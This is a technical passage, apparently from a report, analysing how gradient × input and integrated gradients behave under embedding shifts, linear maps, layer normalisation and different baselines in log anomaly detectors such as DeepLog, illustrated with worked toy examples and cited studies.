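Gradient × input gives ERROR a positive score in the first detector and a negative score in the second, although both detectors give every log the same alarm score. The shift moved 3 units of the output from the key to the bias. Moving both embeddings by $(s-2, 0)$ and setting $b = 2 - s$ gives ERROR a gradient × input of $s$, for any $s$ we choose. With OPEN as the baseline, ERROR scores +3 under all of these shifts. Because this model is linear, +3 is also the exact effect of replacing OPEN with ERROR.

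Larger detectors have the same freedom if the first thing they do with an embedding is multiply it by a matrix $W$ and add a bias, since

$$W(e + c) + (b - Wc) = We + b .$$

An LSTM applies the same $W$ and $b$ at every step, so one change to the bias compensates for the shift across the whole window. Weight decay penalizes large parameter values, so it probably keeps the origin fairly close to the keys, but it does this regardless of what the events mean.

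### Stretching the space instead of shifting it

We can also stretch, rotate or skew the embedding space with an invertible matrix $A$ and let the next layer undo the change. Combining this with a shift $c$, the new embedding is $e' = Ae + c$, and the new network computes $F'(e') = F(A^{-1}(e' - c))$. By the chain rule, the gradient becomes $q' = (A^{-1})^\top q$, and therefore

$$e' \cdot q' = e \cdot q + c \cdot q' , \qquad (e'_j - e'_k) \cdot q' = (e_j - e_k) \cdot q .$$

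The first equation shows that the linear map does not change gradient × input, but the shift adds a term. Neither the map nor the shift appears in the second equation.

The norm of the gradient behaves the opposite way, because shifting the embeddings doesn't change $q$ but a linear map can reverse a ranking. Suppose the gradient is $(1, -1)$ at one position of a window and $(2, 0)$ at another, with lengths 1.4 and 2. If we divide the second coordinate of every embedding by ten and multiply the weights applied to it by ten, the gradients become $(1, -10)$ and $(2, 0)$. The first position was the less sensitive of the two and is now about five times as sensitive as the second. Among linear maps, only rotations and reflections are guaranteed to preserve every gradient's length.

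Taking the norm of the component scores $e_i q_i$ has both weaknesses. For ERROR in the first detector, the scores are 3 and −1, and their norm is 3.2. Rotating the embedding space by 45 degrees changes the scores to 2 and 0 and the norm to 2, while their sum remains 2.

| Score for the key that occurred | After a shift | After an invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | changes | same |
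| Norm of the gradient | same | changes |
| Norm of the component scores of gradient × input | changes | changes |
| Gradient × input with the mean embedding subtracted | same | same |
| Gradient × difference between two real keys | same | same |

The mean correction passes both tests because the mean moves with the keys, but passing doesn't make an estimate accurate. A shift or linear map also leaves the curvature term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$ unchanged, so it can't bring a first-order estimate closer to the real replacement effect.

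These results complicate a standard requirement called implementation invariance. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as two functionally equivalent models giving the same attributions for the same instance. Whether gradient × input meets this requirement depends on which inputs count. If every vector counts, the two detectors above are different functions, because one outputs 0 and the other 3 on the vector $(0, 0)$, and the requirement doesn't apply to them. If only OPEN and ERROR count, the detectors are equivalent and gradient × input fails the requirement. The second reading is the relevant one for a log detector, because no log can reveal the difference between the two functions and so an operator has no use for it.

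### Constant shifts in image classifiers

The best-known demonstration of the shift problem uses images and comes from *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017). The researchers trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network whose first-layer biases cancel the subtraction. Both networks have the same weights, gradients and predictions, and both are 98.3% accurate. The researchers proposed that an attribution method should give both the same explanation, a property they call input invariance.

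Plain gradients passed, as did two methods that trace which input patterns excite a neuron. Gradient × input failed because the white strokes of the digit have the value 0 in the second encoding, so they score zero whatever the gradient is, while the empty background can get a nonzero score. IG failed with the zero vector as its baseline but passed with a baseline set to the darkest pixel value in the data. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, failed. Averaging a method's scores over noisy copies of the image did not change whether it passed.

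Kindermans and colleagues then chose shifts to make the methods that had passed fail. When the constant was an image of a checkered box, even IG with the dark baseline failed. They also solved for the shift that would make gradient × input on one digit equal a picture of a cat. They limited the shift to ±0.3 to keep the digit visible, and the cat appeared in the explanations from gradient × input, LRP and IG with either baseline. Of the attribution methods they tried, only PatternAttribution was unaffected. It estimates a direction of variation from the covariance of the data, which adding a constant doesn't change.

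The test is arguably unfair to IG, because a zero baseline means a black image in the first encoding and a white one in the second. The two runs therefore compare the digit with different images, and their attributions should differ. If the baseline shifts with the data, so that the black image becomes the checkered box, IG gives the same scores for both networks. Kindermans and colleagues make a similar point, noting that normalising the data to counter the shift would solve the problem for many of the methods, but they regard this as a case-by-case fix.

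The objection is weaker for event keys. Black is a real pixel value, so a change of encoding determines its new value. The zero vector in an embedding table usually doesn't represent any key, so a change of embedding doesn't determine what should replace it as the baseline. Gradient × input has no baseline to adjust.

Log attributions can also be made to show a chosen pattern, as with the cat, and this needs no clipping. A shift $c$ adds $c \cdot q_t$ to the score at position $t$. With 32 numbers per key and a window of ten, choosing ten scores in advance gives ten linear equations in the 32 entries of $c$, which have a solution as long as the ten gradients $q_t$ are linearly independent. Someone could therefore pick any ten scores for a given alarm and supply a detector that produces them, without changing its predictions on any log. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a person would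 notice a cat on top of a digit, but couldn't check a language or audio model by eye in this way. A list of ten scores for ten log events can't be checked by eye either.

### Keys coded as integers

A detector that reads each key as a raw integer in effect has a one-dimensional embedding, whose positions the parser assigned. EGH400-1 Documentation describes a re-implementation of DeepLog, the network of Du and colleagues, that reads keys this way. That re-implementation comes from loglizer, the LogPAI team's public collection of log anomaly detectors. The documentation for another DeepLog implementation specifies one-hot encoding instead. Bhusal and colleagues give their model's window size and number of keys but not its encoding, although the encoding determines what their gradients refer to.

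With two keys, swapping their numbers can reverse an attribution's sign. Suppose OPEN is 1 and ERROR is 2, and a linear model outputs −1 for OPEN and 2 for ERROR. The model is $3n - 4$, and gradient × input for ERROR is $3 \times 2 = 6$. If OPEN is 2 and ERROR is 1, the model must be $-3n + 5$ to give the same outputs, and ERROR's score is −3. The difference from OPEN is still +3, because swapping two points on a line is a reflection followed by a shift.

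Even that no longer holds if we add a third key, CLOSE, with an output of 0. A smooth model then has to bend to pass through all three points, and the bend depends on their order. The simplest case is the parabola through them.

| Numbering | Slope at ERROR | Gradient × input for ERROR | Estimated effect of ERROR → OPEN | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN 1, CLOSE 2, ERROR 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 | −5 | −3 |
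| OPEN 1, ERROR 2, CLOSE 3 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −3 |

A trained network would fit some other curve, but it would still have to bend differently for each numbering. Renumbering the keys and retraining therefore changes all the gradient scores, including the replacement estimates that shifts and linear maps leave alone. A lookup table doesn't have this problem, because renumbering only reorders its rows. (Under integer coding, whichever key has the number 0 always gets a gradient × input of zero.)

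Integers are reasonable inputs when they count something. Many older detectors use a message count vector. Each entry is the number of times one template occurs in the sequence (Wu, Li and Khomh, 2023, *On the Effectiveness of Log Representation for Log-based Anomaly Detection*). Zero means the event didn't happen, and an increase of 1 means one more occurrence. Gradient × input is a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if all occurrences of the event were removed, which is a change that could occur in a log.

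That interpretation needs sequences of varying length. In a window of exactly ten keys, the counts always sum to 10, so their gradients can contain an arbitrary constant, as one-hot gradients do. Counts also discard the order of events, although that may matter little on HDFS. In a later comparison by Wu and colleagues, a small neural network given counts reached an F1 score of 0.998 on HDFS, against 0.993 for a Transformer given randomly chosen key vectors and the time of each event. On BGL, a set of supercomputer logs, the count-based network scored 0.612 and the Transformer 0.915.

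### Layer normalisation

Transformers such as BERT, a widely used language model, contain a step that can make gradient × input vanish altogether. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's components from each of them and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(v)_i = \frac{v_i - \mathrm{mean}(v)}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}(v)}} ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a network applies this directly to the vector $v$ at some position and uses $v$ nowhere else. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, doubling $v$ doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the output stays the same. In general $F(\alpha v) = F(v)$ for every positive $\alpha$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$ and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives

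$$v \cdot \nabla F(v) = 0 .$$

The component scores of gradient × input at that position sum to exactly zero, however much the output depends on the key. For example, let $v = (2, 0, -2)$ and let the output be the first component after normalisation, which is 1.22. The gradient is about $(0.10, -0.20, 0.10)$, and its dot product with $v$ is zero.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the version that includes $\varepsilon$. If $R_{\text{after}}$ is the total gradient × input score just after the normalisation, the total just before it is

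$$R_{\text{before}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}(v)}\, R_{\text{after}} .$$

With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, one part in a hundred thousand gets through. Ali and colleagues describe averaging over the tokens in a sequence, but the algebra is the same when averaging over the components of a single token's vector, as in BERT. The cancellation then happens separately at every position.

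BERT normalises the sum of three vectors, one for the token, one for its position and one for the segment of text it belongs to. The result above applies to this sum, so the token's own score need not be zero, but it must cancel the sum of the position and segment scores. For example, if the vector $(2, 0, -2)$ is the sum of a token vector $(3, 0, -1)$ and a position vector $(-1, 0, -1)$, the token scores +0.2 and the position −0.2. Subtracting a constant vector from every position vector and adding it to every token vector changes no output, because the position table offsets the shift as the bias does in an LSTM. If we move $(-1, 0, -1)$ in this way, the token vector becomes $(2, 0, -2)$, the position vector becomes zero, and both scores are zero.

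The replacement estimate $(e_j - e_k) \cdot q$ keeps its usual meaning. The position and segment vectors are the same before and after the replacement, so they cancel in the difference between the two sums.

The cancellation doesn't occur in the original DeepLog, which has no layer normalisation. It also fails in language models that carry the raw embedding past the normalisation on a separate path, because doubling the embedding then changes its weight relative to what later layers add. The log Transformer of Wu and colleagues passes each template vector through a fully connected layer and adds a position or time term before the first encoder layer, so the cancellation doesn't apply to the template vector there either. LogBERT uses BERT's training scheme and learns an embedding for each key, but whether it normalises straight after the lookup needs checking in the code.

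Ali and colleagues show that attention heads, as well as layer normalisation, break completeness. This happens in attention heads because the weights used to mix information between positions depend on the input. To fix both problems, they treat the attention weights and the normalisation's denominator as constants during the backward pass, then compute gradient × input as usual. In the small example, freezing the denominator gives a gradient of $(0.41, -0.20, -0.20)$, whose product with $v$ is 1.22, the full output.

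The test started from a text of "unknown" tokens, restored the real words from the highest score to the lowest, and measured how quickly the model's probability for the correct class recovered. On SST-2 film reviews, freezing both the attention weights and the normalisation denominators raised the area under the recovery curve from 0.847 for ordinary gradient × input to 0.908. Freezing only the denominators gave 0.907 and freezing only the attention weights gave 0.855, so nearly all of the gain came from freezing the denominators. The improvement was larger for emotions in tweets (0.652 to 0.750) and negligible for digit images (0.942 to 0.948).

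Freezing the denominator improves the rankings but changes what the score means. The frozen network matches the real one at the input being explained but generally not elsewhere, so its gradient no longer estimates the effect of replacing this key with another. Each score also applies to the sum of the key's vector and its position vector. Ali and colleagues' method restores the total but does not determine how much of each position's share comes from the event rather than from its position.

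### Summing the components or taking their norm

A sum keeps the sign and a norm discards it, so the two can give opposite impressions of the same word. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which BERT's gradient has its largest norm at "eastwood". Gradient × input gives the same word the lowest score in the sentence, and IG puts it in the middle. The paper notes that a developer who suspects the model reacts to names couldn't tell whether this example supports the suspicion.

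Comparative studies give only partial guidance on whether to sum a token's component scores or take their norm. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared explanation methods on three tasks and three kinds of network. It included versions that average the component scores, which ranks tokens exactly as summing does, and versions that take the Euclidean norm. Gradient-based methods did best overall, but that finding is about the whole family and doesn't show whether a sum or a norm is better. One of the study's tests masks words in order of decreasing score and measures how fast performance drops. A signed score should have an advantage there if its signs are right, because the words that support the prediction are masked first, whereas a norm also puts words that count against the prediction near the top.

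Bastings and colleagues trained BERT and an LSTM on text with planted tokens that determined the label, and checked whether each method ranked those tokens first. They tried six versions of the plain gradient, two of gradient × input and eight of IG. The choice of version often mattered. For BERT, the norm of the gradient worked very well, even though earlier authors had dismissed it as too simple. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) uses the Euclidean norm of the gradient for BERT because of this result.

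The gradient norm's success with BERT may be partly due to layer normalisation. Multiplying the gradient by the token's vector introduces the cancellation between token and position scores, which the norm avoids. The norm's own weakness is also milder in BERT, because no linear layer directly follows the lookup to absorb an arbitrary linear map of the embeddings. Rescaling all three embedding tables divides the gradient by the same factor at every position, so the ranking doesn't change. Neither advantage carries over to an LSTM detector. The test also favoured norms because it required finding each planted token but not determining the direction of its effect.

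The plain average of the gradient's components, one of the versions that Bastings and colleagues list, cannot work for BERT. Adding the same number to every component of a vector doesn't change its layer-normalised value, so the gradient's components always sum to zero, and any ranking based on their average reflects only rounding errors.

The sign of an attribution matters more in a log than in the planted-token test, because an operator looking at an alarm wants to know whether an exception made the next event more or less surprising. If only a position's sensitivity matters, the root mean square of the estimated effects of putting each other key there gives an unsigned score that doesn't change under shifts or linear maps of the embedding table. In the three-key toy example, where the estimated effects were 0.7 and −0.4, the score is 0.57. It is still a first-order estimate, but it is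 in the units of the detector's output, so it doesn't depend on how length is measured in the table.

### Learned vectors and vectors from template text

One-hot vectors put every pair of keys at the same distance, even though events are related. *Multi-Scale One-Class Recurrent Neural Networks for Discrete Event Sequence Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives this as a reason to use learned embeddings, and adds that one-hot vectors become unwieldy when a system has tens of thousands of event types. Most designs have also moved toward learned embeddings. Of six log analysis systems in the survey *Using Deep Learning to Solve Computer Security Challenges* (2019), only DeepLog used one-hot vectors without learning an embedding.

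A learned embedding table reflects whatever helped the network predict, while a table built from the templates' wording reflects language. Detectors build the second kind in different ways. Wu and colleagues describe LogRobust, which combines pretrained word vectors, giving distinctive words more weight, and NeuralLog, which skips the parser and runs each message through BERT after removing numbers and special characters.

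Log templates with similar wording can differ in significance. Bhusal and colleagues list the HDFS templates "PktResponder* for blk* terminating" and "PktResponder* for blk* Interrupted", of which only the first is routine. They differ in one word, so a text-based table is likely to place them close together. A detector that treats them differently must then change its output sharply over a short distance, and the replacement estimate is only good if the gradient at one of them captures that change. *OneLog* notes that LogAnomaly's method for vectorising templates tries to reduce this problem by using lists of synonyms and antonyms, so that words with opposite meanings don't end up together merely because they occur in similar sentences.

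When a template's vector is a weighted sum of word vectors, $e_k = \sum_m a_m u_m$, gradient × input splits exactly into a share $a_m\, u_m \cdot q$ for each word. These shares depend on the choice of origin, as the total does. Most of them also correspond to edits that produce no existing template. For example, the program cannot print the same line without the word "Interrupted", so that word's share does not show that it raised the alarm score.

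Text-based embeddings help with keys that never appeared in training. A learned vector for such a key keeps its random starting values, whereas a text-based vector shares directions with the vectors of similar events that did occur, so training has adjusted at least some of the weights applied to it. The estimated effect of inserting the key is then based on events with similar wording, which is better than a random number but could still be wrong.

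Wu and colleagues gave a Transformer either sentence embeddings of the templates or a random vector for each template, which shows which events occurred but nothing about their wording. On HDFS, the F1 scores were 0.995 with text and 0.996 with random vectors. On BGL, the scores were 0.993 and 0.919, and the gap was similar on Spirit, another set of supercomputer logs. Wu and colleagues split the HDFS sessions at random but the other logs by date, so part of the gap on BGL and Spirit may come from templates that first appear in the test period, where random vectors don't help.

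The HDFS result means that the geometry of the table can be arbitrary without harming detection. The two tables can even support exactly the same detector. With 29 keys and 384 numbers per key, an invertible linear map plus a shift can turn the text-based table into the random one, provided that the 29 vectors in each table are affinely independent (the 28 differences from any one of them are linearly independent). The weights of the fully connected layer that follows can be adjusted to compensate, so a detector built on sentence embeddings has an equivalent built on random vectors that gives the same output on every sequence. Gradient × input and the norm of the gradient will generally differ between these two detectors, while the replacement estimates will be identical. Two separate training runs wouldn't produce equivalent detectors, because the starting geometry influences which solution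 a network finds. The replacement estimates would then differ because the detectors do.

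## What does integrated gradients measure between a baseline and a key?

A replacement estimate uses the slope at a single point, the vector of the key that occurred. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up slopes along a straight line from a baseline to that vector. With event keys, no log can produce the inputs between the two ends of the line. IG's inventors knew this, because they applied the method to categorical inputs from the start.

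### Scaling a categorical input down to zero

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) introduced IG in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* to avoid saturation, where the output has levelled off at the real input. They scaled the input down towards zero and added up the gradients at each scale, which they called interior gradients. In an image classifier, the score for most images levelled off at about a fifth of the real brightness.

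They also tried the method on a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a biological target. Each atom enters as a one-hot vector for its type, so scaling can reduce a carbon atom's entry from 1 to 0.4 while the other entries stay at 0. They acknowledge that such inputs don't describe valid molecules, but argue that they are still valid inputs for the network because its operations treat all inputs as real numbers and the scaled entries stay between 0 and 1. They also speculate that the ReLUs switch on one after another as the input grows, so the path includes most of the switching that contributes to the prediction.

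Their third network, an LSTM that predicts the next word of a text, is close to DeepLog. They multiplied the embeddings of the ten preceding words by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In 19 of 20 passages, the predicted probability started near zero, fluctuated, and flattened out near $\alpha = 1$. After the words "the shareholders claimed more", the network gave "than" a probability of 0.53. IG attributed 0.66 to "more", 0.19 to "claimed", −0.14 to "shareholders" and −0.18 to "the", which add up to 0.53. The plain gradient gave "more" −0.0009. The IG scores look more sensible, but if the probability is flat near the real sentence, they come mostly from points where every word's embedding is scaled down.

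### The total depends only on the endpoints

By completeness, the scores sum to $F(v) - F(v')$. If the baseline is a window of real keys, anyone can check this total by running the detector on both windows. The total then depends only on the detector's outputs for two discrete inputs, regardless of how it behaves along the path between them.

Bhusal and colleagues explained the window 4, 10, 9, 13, 6, 7, 10, 13, 6, 10. If the baseline is the same window with the interruption, key 7, replaced by the routine key 10, the other nine positions don't change. They score zero, and key 7 gets the entire difference in the detector's output. IG then gives the exact effect of the replacement, with no error from curvature, but it uses many gradient evaluations to calculate a number we could get by running the detector twice.

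The same shortcut applies to sequential IG, a variant that moves one word at a time from the baseline while holding the others fixed. By completeness, a word's component scores sum to the change in output when the baseline vector replaces that word, so one run of the model per word, plus one for the original text, would give the same word scores. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, measured sequential IG's running time at 4.66 seconds per short text, against 0.45 for ordinary IG.

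When the baseline is not a sequence of real keys, even the total can be arbitrary. For example, the term $10(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1)$ is zero for every real key but −10 at the zero vector. With a zero baseline, adding it to a three-key detector's output raises both the total and the score at that position by 10. Along a line between two real keys, the entries always sum to 1, so the term stays zero and the IG scores don't change. A baseline of real keys therefore needs no correction for the off-simplex component.

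### The points in between divide the total

When two or more positions differ from the baseline, completeness no longer determines the individual scores. Suppose the baseline has routine events at two positions, where the real window has an exception and an interruption. Let $x_1$ run from 0 to 1 as the first position moves from the routine event to the exception, and let $x_2$ do the same for the interruption. The detector outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Three functions that behave this way are

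$$f = x_1x_2, \qquad g = x_1x_2^2, \qquad h = x_1x_2 + 6x_1(1-x_1)x_2 .$$

They agree on all four real combinations, because $x_2^2 = x_2$ and $x_1(1-x_1) = 0$ whenever the variables are 0 or 1.

On the straight path, $x_1 = x_2 = \alpha$. Each variable travels a distance of 1, so its IG score is just the integral of its partial derivative. For $f$, both derivatives equal $\alpha$ and both scores are $\tfrac12$. For $g$, the derivatives are $\alpha^2$ and $2\alpha^2$, which integrate to $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$. For $h$,

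$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 (7\alpha - 12\alpha^2)\,d\alpha = -\tfrac12, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 (7\alpha - 6\alpha^2)\,d\alpha = \tfrac32 .$$

| Function | Output halfway along the path | Score for the exception | Score for the interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0.25 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $g$ | 0.125 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| $h$ | 1 | −1/2 | 3/2 |

All three detectors raise the alarm on the same windows, and removing either event stops it. Yet an operator would conclude from the scores for $f$ that the two events contributed equally to the alarm, and from the scores for $h$ that the exception counted against it.

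Replacing the 6 in $h$ with any number $c$ changes the scores to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{c}{6}$ and $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{c}{6}$, so any pair of scores that sums to 1 is possible. In a window of ten keys that all differ from the baseline, any ten scores with the right sum can be produced with nine such terms, one for each pair of neighboring positions.

A real detector has more than two possible keys at each position, and the added term must be zero for all of them. Let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be the one-hot entries for the actual key and the baseline key at the first position. In a real window, only one entry at that position can be 1, so the product $u_a u_b$ is zero for every key. On the path, the product equals $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, the same as $x_1(1-x_1)$, and replacing $x_1(1-x_1)$ with $u_a u_b$ gives the same scores.

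Ordinary network parts have this freedom too. Two ReLU units can compute

$$\max(0,\,2x-1) + \max(0,\,1-2x) = |2x-1| ,$$

which is 1 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ but falls to 0 halfway. If $x$ is a one-hot entry, the sum is the same for every real key, and a bias in the next layer can cancel it.

So a detector's discrete behaviour does not determine how IG divides the total. The proof doesn't show that training produces a function as lopsided as $h$.

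### Why the axioms don't prevent this

Implementation invariance requires equivalent detectors to get the same attributions. Whether IG satisfies it depends, as with gradient × input, on which inputs are used to judge equivalence. Sundararajan and colleagues use all vectors of real numbers. By that standard $f$, $g$ and $h$ are not equivalent, because their outputs differ halfway along the path, so the axiom permits different attributions. If only actual keys count, the three detectors are equivalent and IG violates the axiom.

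The other axioms have the same loophole. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that IG is the only path method that always preserves symmetry. A method preserves symmetry if it gives two variables equal scores whenever swapping them never changes the function and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. Swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ never changes $g$ on an actual window. But $g(\tfrac12, 1) = \tfrac12$ while $g(1, \tfrac12) = \tfrac14$, so $g$ isn't symmetric over the real numbers, and IG can give $x_1$ and $x_2$ unequal scores.

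Another axiom, Dummy, requires a score of zero for any input that has no effect on the function. The function $x_2 + 6x_1(1-x_1)x_2$ equals $x_2$ on real windows, so the first key makes no difference in any context. But IG gives the first key a score of −1 and the second key a score of 2.

The Shapley–Shubik method uses only combinations of the endpoint values, so it gives one half to each event for $f$, $g$ and $h$. Sundararajan and colleagues object that some of these combinations may be very different from anything seen during training. The objection is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to IG's own path when the inputs are event keys, because that path passes through fractions of a key, which cannot occur in a log, while a combination of real keys might.

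### Does half a key mean anything to a trained network?

The argument against using the points between the baseline and the key is that training never constrained the model's output there. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a model's behaviour far from its training data extrapolation rather than interpretation. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers a model that matches the truth wherever there are data but differs elsewhere. Its training and test errors are zero, but explanations that rely on its behaviour away from the data can be badly wrong.

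People can exploit this. The same paper describes how Slack and colleagues took models that relied entirely on sensitive features, such as race, and changed their behavior only on inputs outside the data. The models' decisions on real cases stayed biased, but their Shapley values, which are computed by mixing feature values from different inputs, no longer gave those features any weight. Someone could manipulate IG in the same way by adding terms like the one in $h$.

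The problem can appear without tampering. In a test on synthetic data, *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) explained an outlier detector whose correct explanation was known. Shapley values computed from unrealistic mixtures ranked one feature above three that should have ranked higher. The detector's outputs on those mixtures were distributed very differently from its outputs on actual data. This is evidence that an anomaly detector can behave oddly on inputs unlike its data, although the mixtures are not the points on IG's path.

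Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, offer the best evidence on the other side. They gave six pretrained language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, vectors that lay between the embeddings of two words, without changing the models' weights. When they asked Llama 3 whether a point between "apples" and "bananas" was red, its answer changed smoothly from yes to no along the line, but when they asked whether it was a fruit, the answer was always yes. For points between "cats" and "dogs", the answer to whether it was an animal was also always yes, while the answer to whether it meowed depended on the point's position.

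For a broader test, they used 50 pairs of objects and asked about four properties per pair, one that both objects have, one that neither has, one that only the first has, and one that only the second has. They moved from one object to the other in 40 steps and compared the steepest change in the answer with its overall range. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 changed more abruptly than the other four models. The sensible answers are more impressive than the smoothness, some of which is guaranteed because a network built from continuous functions can't jump.

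They also tried to make a word partly present by reducing its weight in the model's attention. When they did this to four repetitions of "apple", Llama 3's count of the fruits passed through 1, 2, 3 and 4. Over 200 counting tasks, the models gave 2.9 times as many distinct answers as they would have if the weight had made no difference. The models evidently respond in an orderly way to a partly present word, but IG scales the embedding and doesn't change the attention formula.

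One of their results shows why in-between points that are meaningful to the model can still distort how IG divides the total between words. Asked for the most common colour of a point on the line between apples and bananas, Llama 3, Gemma 1, Mistral and, to some extent, Gemma 2 answered "green" around the middle. The probability of "green" therefore rises and then falls along the path, much as $x_1(1-x_1)$ does. If only this word moves, the rise and fall cancel, and IG still gives the correct difference between the endpoints. If other words move at the same time, the rise and fall can shift credit from one word to another.

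### From language models to a detector with 29 keys

Marro and colleagues' results may not apply to log detectors. Their experiments moved a single word between two alternatives that both fit the sentence. IG with a zero or padding baseline moves all ten keys of a DeepLog window at once, starting from a sequence that may be unlike anything in the training data.

Llama 3 also has a much larger vocabulary, with about 128,000 tokens, many of them close in meaning, and its training text used them in an enormous range of contexts. This encourages the model to treat nearby vectors similarly. DeepLog learned only 29 keys from a few thousand HDFS sessions, probably with many repeats, and it has no intermediate events comparable to the other fruits that a language model knows. Even if each key had a learned vector of 32 numbers, the 29 vectors could be arranged so that none lay between any two others.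 Good predictions at those 29 points therefore put little constraint on the output between them.

A small network could still be better behaved than a large one, because it has fewer layers that can bend the output. We can check this for a particular alarm by plotting the output against $\alpha$, as Sundararajan and colleagues did for their LSTM. IG already runs the network at these points, so the plot takes almost no extra computation. For $h$, the curve rises to 1.41 and then falls to 1, which is a clear warning. A well-behaved curve is weaker evidence, because the curves for $f$ and $g$, $\alpha^2$ and $\alpha^3$, both rise steadily from 0 to 1 and yet the scores differ.

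### What should stand for an absent event?

A black image can reasonably represent the absence of input, but every position in a full DeepLog window holds an event, so choosing a baseline means choosing what to compare that event with. Suppose a detector outputs 1 for a routine ending at one position, 2 for an exception and 4 for an interruption, with the other keys fixed. The exception scores +1 if the baseline is the routine ending and −2 if it is the interruption. Both scores are correct, and their signs differ because they compare the exception with different events.

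The table covers the usual choices. Its last column describes what the total compares the real window with.

| Baseline | Did training include it? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector at every position | Usually not | An artificial input at the origin of the embedding space |
| Padding at every position | Padding perhaps, an empty window probably not | A session with no events |
| Mask at every position | Only if training hid whole windows | A window whose events are all unknown |
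| Mean embedding at every position | No | An artificial input at the centre of the key vectors |
| One common normal key, repeated | The key yes, ten copies in a row probably not | A window containing only that event |
| Many normal windows, with the scores averaged | Yes | The average output on normal windows |

Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the zero vector isn't a valid input for a text network, but they defend it as a baseline. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector represents the limit of unimportance. This argument is weak for event keys. One-hot vectors all have length 1, and in a vocabulary of 29 keys even a routine event helps predict what comes next. The score also depends on the arbitrary origin of the embedding table. With one-hot inputs, the zero vector does have a mechanical meaning, because the LSTM takes a step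 using only its biases and memory, but training never included such a step.

Padding is filler that brings short sequences up to a fixed length. If a detector reads only full windows of ten keys, its training data may have contained no padding, which would leave its padding vector untrained. If short sessions were padded, the training data contained padding only in particular places, such as before the first event, and not in the middle of a window. In PyTorch, the padding row of an embedding table is the zero vector by default, so the zero and padding baselines can be identical.

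Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that input attribution needs a baseline that the model has learned to treat as "no information at this position". Otherwise, they say, the change in output reflects the model's extrapolation rather than the role of the input. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore text in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, has been replaced by masks (special tokens that hide the real ones), so fully masked text is familiar to it. Standard next-token training doesn't provide such a baseline, and neither does DeepLog's next-key training.

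LogBERT-style detectors train with masks, but BERT's original scheme selects only about 15% of tokens for prediction, so a window with every key masked is far from their training data. Training on masks also helps only with the masked endpoint of the path. Even Steerling-8B never trains on a vector halfway between the mask and a word.

For a linear detector, the output at the mean embedding equals the average output over the keys. This generally fails if the detector is nonlinear. With $F(e) = e^2$ and two keys embedded at $1$ and $-1$, the mean embedding is $0$ and its output is $0$, although both keys give an output of $1$. An attribution score that uses the mean embedding as its baseline is then measured relative to an input whose output differs from that of both keys.

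A baseline that repeats a common normal key avoids artificial vectors, but every occurrence of that key in the input then scores exactly zero, because its vector is the same in the baseline and the input. If the baseline is key 10, this happens at three of the ten positions in Bhusal and colleagues' window, however much those events contributed to the alarm.

Averaging over many normal windows removes most of this blind spot, since few events match all the baselines. One computes IG from each window separately and averages the scores. The averaged scores sum to the model's output at the input minus its average output on the normal windows. A hundred baselines with 50 steps each need 5,000 gradient evaluations, which is manageable for a small LSTM. Every endpoint is a real window, so the total depends only on the model's outputs for real windows, but how that total is divided among the events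 still depends on the gradients along each of the hundred lines.

### Experiments that compare baselines

Aghababaei and colleagues compared four IG baselines on a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that measures how strongly a text expresses goal-directed action. They used about 4,700 tweets, film-review sentences and sentences from personal stories. For each baseline, they recorded how much the output changed when they removed the words with the largest IG scores, and how close it stayed to the original when they kept only those words.

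Zero, padding and mean baselines performed about equally on the first two measures, and the mask did slightly but consistently worse. The third measure was the gap between the sum of the scores and the true difference in outputs, which comes from approximating the integral with a finite sum. The mask had the smallest gap, followed by the zero vector, and padding and the mean did worst. Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero vector with 300 steps, partly because the model's output on it was usually closest to neutral.

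These results are less reassuring for log analysis than they seem. The removal tests ranked words by the absolute value of their scores, so a baseline that reversed the sign of a word's score without changing its size would have done just as well. The third measure concerns only the accuracy of the arithmetic. The mask did worst on the removal tests even though RoBERTa's original training included masks. This may be because the training hid only a small share of each text, whereas the baseline hides every word.

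The same comparison included GradientSHAP, which samples gradients on lines from randomly chosen baselines to the input. It did worse than IG but ran in about a tenth of the time, so the result is weak evidence about how well careful averaging over many normal windows would work.

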